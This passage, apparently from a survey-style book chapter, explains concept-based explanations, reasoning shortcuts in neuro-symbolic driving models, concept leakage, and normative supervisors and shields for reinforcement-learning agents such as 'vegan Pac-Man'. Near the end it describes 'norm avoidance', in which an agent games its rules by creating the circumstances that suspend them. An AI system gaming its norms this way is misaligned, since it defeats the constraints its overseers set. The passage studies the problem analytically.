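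An earlier experiment came closer to testing whether people understand the model itself. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes how Been Kim and her co-workers trained image classifiers on pictures with captions. Fifty people had to work out which classifiers relied on the object in the picture and which relied on the caption. With saliency maps, 52% got it right, about what guessing would produce. With scores showing how much each concept mattered to the classifier, they were almost always right.

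### When the right word is missing

If the user has no concept for the skull, the search should eventually rule out every candidate explanation and report that a concept is missing, a warning MYCIN did not have. The system can then ask for more concepts, perhaps highlighting the relevant part of the screen as a hint, and test whatever the user suggests.

However, the warning only works if no other candidate passes the tests. Suppose that, in the sampled region, the agent can move left exactly when a torch is visible. "Torch visible" will pass every test, and the user will get a wrong explanation that looks well supported. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that explanations made from the user's own concepts can easily feed confirmation bias. Hewitt and colleagues object to familiar labels for the same reason, and give the example of a unit in an OpenAI network that researchers called the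 "sentiment neuron" because it tracked sentiment reasonably well.

A vocabulary can also be nearly complete and still useless. Yeh and colleagues define a completeness score:

(accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

Some staircase lights have a switch at each end, and flipping either switch changes the light. Someone who knows the position of both switches can predict whether the light is on, but someone who knows only one can do no better than guess, so a single missing concept lowers the score from 1 to 0. The same happens with twenty switches when one is unknown.

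### Is this why the agent jumped?

"Moving left fails because there is a skull" is a claim about the agent's model of the game. It doesn't follow that the agent jumped because of the skull, any more than Ms Okafor's late claim was the reason the network refused her. If the skull was always in the same place during training, the agent could have learned to jump at that spot, and would still jump there if someone removed the skull. An auditor with access to the model could re-run the samples and confirm the claim about the skull, but that would not show why the agent jumped.

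Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly over its own model, and they warn that where it does not, people may trust it more than they should. They also suggest a more modest use, in which the system explains only why one plan is better than another, however the agent came up with it. That would be enough for a person and a machine planning together. Their experiments do not test the more ambitious use, because no learned agent made the choices that the system explained. The researchers produced the foils, and in Sokoban the plans too, by playing the games themselves.

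*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly lists the method among surrogate models, which stand in for the model that made the decision. The method is also local in that its samples come from around the plan and the foil, so a rule that holds there may fail on the next screen.

### Finding the missing concepts

Language models can also propose the missing words. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts a robot with no predicates. The robot tries out its skills, such as stacking one object on another, and records images before and after each attempt. Sometimes the current vocabulary can't distinguish a success from a failure, so the robot's symbolic model predicts that both attempts will succeed. The refund desk had the same problem when it recorded Mr Haas's and Ms Lind's different situations identically. The system shows GPT-5 the two cases and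 asks for a predicate that distinguishes them. It keeps the predicate only if the predicate fits all the attempts so far well enough.

In a simulated kitchen, the system solved 74% of easy planning problems and 40% of hard ones using the resulting vocabulary and rules, compared with 81% and 58% using a set written by a human expert. The contrasting pairs evidently contributed much of this performance, since the system's success rates fell to 23% and 2% when the researchers had GPT-5 invent predicates from all the images in bulk, without the pairs.

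These experiments measured planning and did not test whether people understood the new words. GPT-5 also decides whether each predicate is true in a given image, so its interpretation of a predicate's name determines what the predicate means. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a similar loop for scientific discovery, in which a language model proposes predicates and a logic program checks them. It cautions that the check can show consistency with stated premises, but not that a predicate matches a real regularity in nature.

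Having more concepts creates the problem of choosing among them. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, keep a concept if dropping it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. Their agents decide using the concepts alone, so the concepts are part of the decision rather than an explanation added later. The selected sets performed as well as hand-picked ones or better. The team also proves a limit on how much long-run reward the agent can lose:

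loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest difference in any action's long-run value between two states that the concepts fail to distinguish, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The guarantee is weak for agents that plan far ahead. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000 times ε. The guarantee also assumes that the classifiers make no errors. The team shows that even nearly perfect classifiers can hide the most important distinction if an adversary chooses where their errors fall.

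For a superhuman system, the missing concept may be one that no human has. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports the chess experiment mentioned earlier, in which the researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations without knowing in advance what they were looking for, then measured how well four grandmasters learned them.

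### Advice from person to machine

Users can also instruct the agent in the same vocabulary. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) describes a user of a simplified Minecraft game who wants the agent to stay out of a storage area, but the agent has no concept for that area. The user explains that the agent has to be in the storage area to pick up a broken ladder, a concept it already has. The system explores at random until it acquires a broken ladder, and treats the moment just before as a likely example of being in the storage area. It looks for more examples nearby, asks the user to label them, trains a classifier and then retrains the agent with a large penalty for entering the area.

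The retrained agent reached its goal and avoided the storage area on all ten maps, while an agent trained without the advice always entered it. Teaching the concept took between 303 and 382 labels, depending on how closely it was linked to one the agent already knew. That is a lot of labelling for a single preference, although later users can reuse the concept. The experiment also replaced the human user with a program that never mislabelled anything.

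Missing concepts are harder to notice when advice is indirect. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that if a person demonstrates a task instead of describing it, the system may interpret the demonstration using only the words it already has. The agents that Raman and colleagues study allow a simpler kind of advice. A person corrects a misread concept while the agent is running, and the agent acts on the corrected value.

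With language models, people can teach a new word directly. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added seven words to Gemma, a small open model from Google, by training only the numbers that represent each word. The words stood for concepts such as single-sentence answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the new word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples.

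The team then asked Gemma what its new words meant. For the word that produced single-sentence answers, Gemma's suggested synonyms included "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 43 sentences to 16. The word also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. A person who read "lack" in an explanation would not know that it meant "brief".

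## A driving model whose symbols mean the wrong thing

In the Gemma experiment, "lack" took on a meaning that no reader would guess. Something similar can happen in a system that decides by explicit rules. Its rules and decisions can be correct even though the network labels a pedestrian as a red light. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut, where a model fits its training data as well as any model could but its concepts do not match the real ones.

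The real-world test used BDD-OIA, a set of about 23,000 dashcam images. For each image, the model predicts which of four actions are safe: driving forward, stopping, turning left or turning right. A neural network reads 21 yes-or-no concepts from the image, such as "red light", "stop sign" and "road clear", and fixed traffic rules turn them into actions. For instance, a red light means stop, and a car that has to stop may not drive forward. DeepProbLog, the system that applies the rules, cannot output a combination of actions that violates them.

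Labelling 21 concepts in every image is expensive, so developers usually train such systems on the final decisions alone. The network has to learn what "red light" means from whether the rules produce the right action.

### Twenty-seven ways to get every answer right

Take a simplified version with two concepts and one rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. An image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, so the car should stop. Suppose the network puts the probability of a red light at 0.9 and of a pedestrian at 0.2. DeepProbLog treats the two as independent:

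probability of stopping = 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92

If the two numbers change places, so that the network correctly favours the pedestrian, the result is still 0.92. Training adjusts the network only according to this result, so it doesn't guide the network towards the correct reading. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that a shortcut already achieves the maximum score, so more ordinary training won't help.

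The 2023 paper gives a formula for counting the mappings from real situations to reported concepts that produce every right decision. In this example, the count is easy to do by hand:

- If there is no hazard, the network must report no hazard, because anything else would stop the car. That leaves one choice.
- If there is only a red light, it can report a red light, a pedestrian or both, since all three stop the car.
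- If there is only a pedestrian, it has the same three choices.
- If there are both, it again has three.

This makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which one has the right meanings and 26 are shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations mean stop, and the number of mappings rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

One of the 26 shortcuts swaps the names "pedestrian" and "red light". *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind in the rules, and *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) investigates when symmetries explain them and when they don't. A developer who noticed the swap could fix it by switching the names back. But 21 of the 26 shortcuts give the same report for at least two different situations, and renaming cannot separate those situations.

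The wording of the rule matters too. If it said only "if there is a hazard, stop", a network that never reported a hazard would never break it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this trivial compliance from compliance in which the symbols have the wrong meanings. The airline's refund rule had a similar gap because it lacked an "only if".

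A network that reads both concepts jointly from the whole image can learn any of the 27 mappings. Suppose instead that one extractor receives only the part of the image with the traffic light, and another only the part where a pedestrian might be. When there is no hazard, both must report nothing. When only the light turns red, the pedestrian extractor's input hasn't changed, so it still reports nothing, and the car stops only if the traffic-light extractor reports the red light. The same argument applies to the pedestrian, so only the correct mapping is possible.

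### The same network in an ambulance

Suppose a developer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The table covers one of the 26 shortcuts, in which the network reports every hazard as a red light.

| In the picture | Network reports | Decision under the old rule | Decision in an emergency | Correct decision in an emergency |
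|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | Nothing | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | **Go** | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | **Go** | Stop |

The network made perfect decisions under the old rule, but under the new one the ambulance drives at pedestrians. Fifteen of the 27 mappings would lead to this in at least one situation.

The rule trace gives little warning that the symbols mean the wrong thing. For a picture of a pedestrian, it reads "red light, therefore stop", which accurately records what the rules did. An outsider who re-runs the decision will get the same result, and has to look at the picture to notice that it contains no red light. A mathematical proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would have the same weakness, since it would cover only the inputs that the network labels "pedestrian".

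In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) tested the emergency rule on computer-generated traffic scenes. They scored decisions by F1, which falls when a model misses things or reports things that aren't there. DeepProbLog fell from 0.80 under the ordinary rules to 0.62 under the emergency rule. Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth instead of probabilities, fell from 0.82 to 0.72. A plain neural network without rules fell the most, from 0.93 to 0.47. No model had good concepts (the best concept score was 0.61), so it is hard to tell how much of each fall came from confused concepts and how much from the unfamiliar task.

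### Decisions and concepts on real roads

The 2023 experiments on BDD-OIA compared several ways of training the network. The scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Decisions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Decisions, plus a bonus for varied concept reports | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Decisions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Decisions, concept labels and the bonus | 68.3 | 61.7 |
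| Concept labels only, with the rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The first row shows the usual way to train such a system, which produces good decisions even though the concepts behind them are poor. For some actions, the network reported the same concepts whatever combination the image contained.

Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 71 and 39. Even with concept labels, the network reached only about 60, partly because the labels were bad. In many images, the concepts that would justify a left turn were labeled "absent". It is fairer to compare 39 with 60, and that difference is still large. Concept labels also lowered the decision score by about three points, so a developer who looked only at decisions would have chosen the network with the worse concepts.

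In their introduction to the subject, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025, revised August 2026), Marconato, Morettin and colleagues note that shortcuts do no harm if people need only accurate decisions that obey the rules. Shortcuts become a problem when people rely on the explanations or reuse the concepts elsewhere, which are two of the main reasons for having a symbolic layer.

### What the remedies cost

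Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misclassify others. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires examples of every combination. With 21 yes-or-no concepts there are about 2.1 million combinations, although many can't occur on a real road. An approach that needs fewer labels is to label a few typical examples of each concept and train the network to classify new images by their similarity to these prototypes. This works only if the network represents images of the same concept similarly.

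Separate extractors worked very well in a simpler task, where the model sees two handwritten digits and learns only their sum. The 2023 team trained three kinds of system on all combinations of digits and kept 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. Between 83% and 100% of these models had learned a shortcut, such as reading the digits in the wrong order. With separate extractors, none had. But separate extractors were not enough when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums and below 1 on the digits.

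Digits are also easy to separate, because each has its own image. In a road scene, the pedestrian has to be located before an extractor can examine that part of the picture. Developers can mark the objects by hand, which is expensive, or use an object detector, which makes mistakes of its own.

Training on several tasks with the same concepts rules out meanings that work for only one of them. In another digit experiment, DeepProbLog scored 0 on the digits after learning sums, 38 after learning products and 99.8 after learning both. In the driving example, also training on the emergency rule would cut the 27 mappings to four, and a third task in which only the red light mattered would leave just the correct one. But somebody has to design suitable tasks and collect the right answers for them, and a badly chosen task may remove one shortcut while leaving another.

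None of these remedies has yet solved the problem for real driving. The 2025 introduction by Marconato and colleagues includes them in a list of ten. On BDD-OIA, four of the ten had not prevented every shortcut, and nobody had evaluated the other six.

Developers can at least check for shortcuts before training. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program, countrss, that expresses the problem as a logical formula and counts its solutions, each of which is a possible shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis* presents a simpler method that checks only whether the rules and data allow any shortcut. In the benchmark paper, countrss handled every task except BDD-OIA, the only one with real traffic images.

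### Reporting doubt about a concept

If a developer can't remove a shortcut, the network can still indicate which concepts are unreliable, but standard systems do this badly. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues measured the average gap between a network's confidence in its concepts and its accuracy in predicting them in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). For DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, the gap was 84 percentage points.

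The BEARS method trains several networks in turn. Each must make accurate decisions, but training also rewards it for labelling the concepts differently from the earlier networks. One network might label pedestrians as red lights, while another labels red lights as pedestrians. If all of them label green lights the same way, their averaged predictions will be confident about green lights and uncertain about the other two concepts.

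BEARS reduced the overall gap from 84 to 58 points. For just the concepts behind driving forward and stopping, the gap fell from 75 to 14. An ordinary group of networks, without the bonus for reading concepts differently, reduced the overall gap only to 79. BEARS takes longer to train because it uses five to ten networks instead of one. A gap of 58 is still very large, so high confidence doesn't prove that a concept is right.

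A model's uncertainty also helps people decide what to label. In a puzzle with coloured shapes, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 label requests when BEARS chose the requests. It levelled off at about 75% when they were chosen at random or by DeepProbLog's own confidence.

A single network can represent this doubt only if it allows the probability of one concept to depend on another. Suppose it cannot distinguish whether the hazard is a pedestrian or a red light, and gives each a probability of 0.5. If it treats them as independent, the probability that neither is there is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rules then give a 25% chance of "go", although the car certainly has to stop, so training steers the network away from these probabilities even though they reflect its uncertainty accurately. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids this problem with a network that fills in the concepts over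 several steps, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. On BDD-OIA, it predicted actions better than BEARS, and its concept predictions and confidence estimates were better than DeepProbLog's.

### Does pretraining fix the concepts?

According to the 2025 introduction, a model already trained on millions of captioned pictures may plausibly have learned to tell pedestrians from traffic lights, because matching pictures to captions resembles training with concept labels on many tasks at once.

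The benchmark by Bortolotti and colleagues included a network built on CLIP, a 2021 model that OpenAI pretrained on images and captions. On the computer-generated traffic scenes, its decision score fell from 0.90 to 0.81 under the emergency rule, the smallest drop of the five systems, but its concept score was the lowest, at 0.43. CLIP doesn't output concepts, so the team had to estimate them from its internal representation, which they warn can add noise. The result suggests that pretraining helps a system cope with a new rule, but it's unclear whether pretraining also produces concepts that people can rely on. CLIP is also much weaker than current models.

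Using a large model to supply the concept labels has its own risks. The introduction cites 2025 studies in which such models failed to recognize some basic visual concepts. It also describes "symbol hallucinations", in which a language model is asked to list concepts and write a program that uses them, and gets the right answers from concepts that don't match the input. The existing theory doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that people wrote fixed rules in advance. Errors in reading facts from text are a related problem, and they matter for checking AI agents.

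### Concept leakage

Even a correct concept can mislead. This problem mostly concerns concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from the input and then use those concepts to make the decision. They resemble the driving model but learn the final step from data instead of using written rules. Developers normally train them with concept labels.

Suppose such a model gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.91 when the person is on the left and 0.97 when the person is on the right. Both scores correctly indicate a pedestrian, but the final step can use the difference to decide which way to turn. This extra information about position is called concept leakage, and a person who reads "pedestrian: yes" can't see it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young"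 and used it to predict that a person was male.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses rounding every score to yes or no, which removes the information in the decimals. Rounding would not help in the ambulance example, where the network reported a plain "yes" for a red light that wasn't there. It can also make decisions worse if the list of concepts is incomplete, because the model may have been using the extra information to make up for a missing concept.

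Leakage can make human corrections backfire. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), replacing a score with the exact true value can reduce accuracy, since it erases the extra information on which the final step relied. The paper measures leakage as follows, counting any negative result as zero:

leakage = the model's accuracy − the best accuracy possible from the true concepts

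If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the extra six points must have come from something else. A model below the limit may still leak information, because this measure detects only accuracy above the limit.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) instead measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. Of four designs, one that represents concepts as probability distributions leaked most, scoring 0.108, compared with 0.052 for the standard design. An energy-based design scored almost zero, at 0.002, but only because it predicted the answer directly from the image, bypassing its concepts. An auditor who saw only the leakage score would therefore have picked the model whose concepts had the least to do with its decisions.

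## Pac-Man under a rule-based supervisor

The driving model's traffic rules were sound, but they relied on symbols that a network could misread. In the arcade game Pac-Man, a program can read every character's position directly from the game's code, so researchers can test rules without that problem. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues did so in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021).

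Pac-Man wins by eating all the food pellets in a maze and loses if a ghost catches it. For a while after it eats a power pellet, the ghosts are "scared", and it can eat them for 200 points each. The agent had learned through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to predict the score each move would lead to, and it chose the move with the highest predicted score. The team then imposed the norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, which conflicts with getting a high score. This version is known as vegan Pac-Man.

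### One move

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3), away from any wall, and a scared ghost is one cell to the north, at (2, 4). Before the agent chooses a move, the supervisor goes through these steps:

1. It translates the game state into facts: the two positions and the ghost's scared state.
2. It works out which moves bring the ghost into range. The ghost can also take a step, so it is in range if it is at most one step from the cell where Pac-Man would end up.
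3. It gives the facts and norms to a theorem prover, a type of solver. Moving within range of a scared ghost counts as eating it, so the prover concludes that the norm forbids those moves.
4. It passes the remaining moves to the agent, which picks the one with the highest predicted score.

The predicted scores in this table are invented:

| Move | New cell | Steps to the ghost | Verdict | Predicted score |
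|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | (2, 4) | 0 | Forbidden | 410 |
| Stop | (2, 3) | 1 | Forbidden | 150 |
| East | (3, 3) | 2 | Permitted | 260 |
| South | (2, 2) | 2 | Permitted | 230 |
| West | (1, 3) | 2 | Permitted | 190 |

The agent goes east under the supervisor, but would otherwise have gone north and perhaps eaten the ghost. The rule trace shows why it didn't go north, but not why it chose east over south, because that choice depends on the learned predictions.

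Sometimes every move breaks the norm, for example when Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then scores each move by the number of rules it would follow minus the number it would break, and offers the agent the highest-scoring ones. Because every rule counts equally, breaking a serious rule lowers the score no more than breaking a trivial one.

Whenever Pac-Man breaks a norm, the supervisor saves a timestamped report with the state of the game. An outsider with the report and the norms can audit the supervisor's verdict by running the prover again. The reports also revealed a gap in the rules. Pac-Man sometimes reached a power pellet and a ghost at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the norm didn't apply. The team identified four risky places in the maze and, without retraining the agent, added a norm that keeps Pac-Man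 out of them when a ghost is near.

In 100 games without the supervisor, the agent ate 1.7 ghosts per game and scored 1,504 points on average. In 100 games with it, the agent ate no ghosts and averaged 1,212 points, but it won 92% of games instead of 87%.

### Shielding

The supervisor checks only the next move, so it can let Pac-Man walk into a trap. Shielding, the technique it derives from, looks further ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a filter, called the shield, from a safety rule and a model of the environment.

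They write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G for "always", X for "at the next step", F for "eventually" and U for "until". One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, its valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Part of the rule reads:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

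The last part means that if the valve is closed now and open in one second, it must also be open in two seconds and in three. Such a formula may be hard for people to read, but a program can translate it into a form it can check at every step.

The model doesn't have to predict exactly what the tank will do. It only gives limits: an open valve lets in one to two litres per second, and between zero and one litre per second flows out. The shield comes from treating control of the tank as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move:

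1. Mark every state that violates the rule.
2. Mark every state from which the environment can force the tank into a marked state, whatever the controller does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.

The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

Opening the valve at 94 litres, for example, breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, and the tank could fill if six litres flow in and none flow out. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least four litres, because three could drain away before the valve can open again.

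Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never violates the rule, during training or afterwards, however badly it has learned. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if a violation could follow in some environment that fits the model. Both proofs assume that the model covers everything the real environment can do and that the shield receives correct readings. If a faulty pipe delivers three litres per second, more than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds. The construction counts behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the shield blocks nothing from then on.

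A shield for vegan Pac-Man could always find a safe move, because ghosts become edible only after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, and Pac-Man can avoid the pellets. But if the shield's model was based on worst-case ghost behavior, it might forbid power pellets even when the ghosts were very unlikely to trap Pac-Man.

### Delivery drones and acceptable risk

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reviews shielding and demonstrates it on simulated delivery drones. In one test, the shield was designed on the assumption that a second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed, even in training, and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed.

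Ruling out every accident is often impossible, so some shields allow an action if the agent could still keep the probability of an accident over a fixed number of steps at or below a limit. In a second test, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. A shield with a limit of zero forced the drone to take a long detour around the buildings. Limits of 3% and 5% let it fly between them, a little further from the walls than the unshielded agent's route. The agents with these limits also learned faster and earned more reward than an agent with no shield or one with a limit of zero.

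However, the shield applies the limit separately at each step. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of crashing over four moves, and a risky move has an 8% chance of causing a crash. The shield allows the move each time because the agent could fly safely from then on. An agent that takes the risk all four times has a 28% chance of crashing (1 − 0.92⁴).

Koenighofer and colleagues call the uses of shields in robotics and autonomous driving first steps. The best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but 30 yes-or-no features are enough to produce a billion combinations. A shield, like the traffic rules in the driving model, also can't correct a vision system that misreads a pedestrian.

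### Rules for after a rule is broken

A safety rule of the kind used in shielding is either kept or broken, and it has nothing to say about what should happen after a violation. Laws and moral norms often do. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, was developed to reason about them. It writes O(p) for "p is obligatory" and treats a prohibition as an obligation not to do something. A standard test case is a set of rules for holiday cottages:

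- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The rule about the sea is an exception. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect only once somebody has broken another rule. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, interpret the rules as follows:

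| Cottage | Fence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inland | None | Complies |
| Inland | White | Breaks one rule |
| Inland | Brown | Breaks two rules |
| By the sea | Any colour | Complies |

The oldest formal system, standard deontic logic, can't represent this. In that system, if something is obligatory, so is everything it implies. A white fence is a fence, so an obligation to have a white fence implies an obligation to have a fence, which contradicts the first rule. It then follows that everything is obligatory.

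In temporal logic, the formula "there is never a fence, and any fence is always white" becomes false as soon as a fence goes up, so it treats white and brown fences alike. Rewriting the rule as "there may be a fence if it is white" doesn't help, because it makes a white fence acceptable instead of just less bad than a brown one.

Norms can also conflict, so a system of norms needs priorities. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner may have to take a child to hospital instead.

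Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless another applicable rule overrides it. A ban on driving through a red light can then coexist with permission to turn right on red when it is safe. The logic's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. But Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, found that contrary-to-duty obligations cause a problem when an agent can take only one action per turn. If the best action is obligatory, all others are forbidden, so the agent gets the same penalty for the second-best action as for the worst.

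Hatschka and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a solver generates every consistent combination of duties and actions. Each combination incurs penalties for the norms it disregards, and the solver chooses the one with the least serious penalties. Penalties have levels, and one penalty at a higher level outweighs any number at lower levels. Missing dinner, for example, incurs a level 2 penalty, and failing to help the child incurs a level 3 penalty. For the fence, the program adds a penalty if an inland cottage has a fence but there is no duty to make it white. The method produced the expected verdicts in the cases they tried.

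### A thousand games

Hatschka and colleagues connected their program to the same Pac-Man software and tested it on 1,000 games. In the "vegetarian" version, the norm protects only the blue ghost.

| Version and logic | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan, defeasible logic | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 | 10.1 s |
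| Vegan, answer sets | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 / 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian, defeasible logic | 94.0% | 1,414 | 0.010 / 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian, answer sets | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 / 0.788 | 6.5 s |

The answer-set version was clearly faster. Hatschka and colleagues also credit it with fewer violations, but the evidence for this is weak. In 1,000 vegan games, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts under the answer-set version and 43 under the older supervisor, a difference that could easily be chance. In the vegetarian game, the older supervisor's results are the same as in its 2021 test of 100 games, so the comparison may be between one blue ghost in 100 games and one in 1,000. The answer-set version also had a lower win rate in the vegetarian game, possibly because it ranks losing a game as better than eating a forbidden ghost.

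Both programs enforce a simple ban here, so the game barely tests the differences between the two logics. A third version, "weak vegan", is more demanding. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must pause for one move after eating any ghost. The rule about the blue ghost takes priority. Pac-Man ate two blue ghosts and 43 orange ones in 1,000 games, so the priority seems to have worked. The extra rules did not slow the program down. Hatschka and colleagues did not run the older supervisor on this version.

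### Training on the verdicts

A filter can leave an agent without a good plan. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car that must not cross private land. If the supervisor intervenes only when the car reaches the boundary, the car has to turn back, although it could have chosen another route at the start. She therefore used the supervisor's verdicts in training as well, with a penalty for every forbidden move. She tested this in a tiny maze with one ghost:

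| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for score only | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| The same agent with a supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained on the verdicts | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Trained on the verdicts, with a supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play. Training alone left about one violation every seven games. Using both gave the best results and kept the rule trace.

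Changing the rules was also easier with the supervisor. In a larger maze, Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts. The supervised agent then ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The agent trained on the verdicts kept avoiding both, because its inputs gave the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour. It learned the difference only after Neufeld gave it separate inputs for each colour.

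Newer methods handle harder norms. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance, since an agent rewarded for compliance may prolong its task to collect more reward. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extends this method to neural networks. In its hardest test, Pac-Man had to eat a ghost early in the game, although another norm forbade eating any ghosts, and then had to pause after each ghost it ate. With the better of two learning algorithms, Pac-Man ate about 1.1 ghosts per game, close to the minimum that the conflict allows, and failed to pause only about three times in 1,000 games. With the same algorithm but no norms, it failed to pause more than three times per game.

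These agents have no filter, so their compliance with the norms isn't guaranteed. The 2026 paper also warns against giving one norm absolute priority. A car that must avoid collisions above all else, for example, would never leave the garage. In Neufeld's larger maze, an agent with strict priorities likewise stayed in its starting position. The newer method therefore lets a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a slight worsening on a major one, so somebody has to decide how much each norm counts.

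Exceptions create another risk. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) pairs a learning agent (Pinocchio) with advisors (Jiminy Cricket) who weigh arguments for and against applying each norm. He describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms. An agent might do this by bringing about the circumstances that suspend a norm. Under the weak vegan rules, eating one ghost lifts the ban on orange ones, so an agent trained only with penalties might learn to break the rule once, early in the game, and collect 200 points for each orange ghost after that.

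### Is a separate justification enough?

The Pac-Man supervisor removes forbidden moves before the agent chooses. *Reasonable Machines* (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020) instead proposes an "ethico-legal governor" that works after a neural network has suggested an action, searching a formal version of the relevant laws and ethical principles for reasons that would justify it. The paper is a manifesto without experiments, and its boldest claim is that "transparency is not needed as long as the system generates post-hoc reasons".

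Benzmüller and Lomfeld base this on the view, held in much of moral psychology, that people act on intuition and find reasons afterwards. They argue that society can ignore the original motive if both the act and the reasons meet its standards. A governor would likewise treat the network's output as an intuition and look for acceptable reasons for it.

The argument works for norms about conduct, such as the ban on eating ghosts or the airline's cap on refunds. But some norms concern the reasons for a decision. The airline's network refused Ms Okafor's claim because of her broken English. The claim was also a day late, so a governor would approve the refusal, with the missed deadline as the justification.

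Benzmüller and Lomfeld could reply that Ms Okafor had no right to the money anyway, which is a good answer if the policy leaves no discretion. But suppose the airline may waive the deadline as a gesture of goodwill, and the network waives it only for people who write fluently. The governor would approve each decision, because it can cite the deadline for any refusal and goodwill for any waiver, while the airline discriminates against people like her. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare many cases or rerun the network on altered emails.

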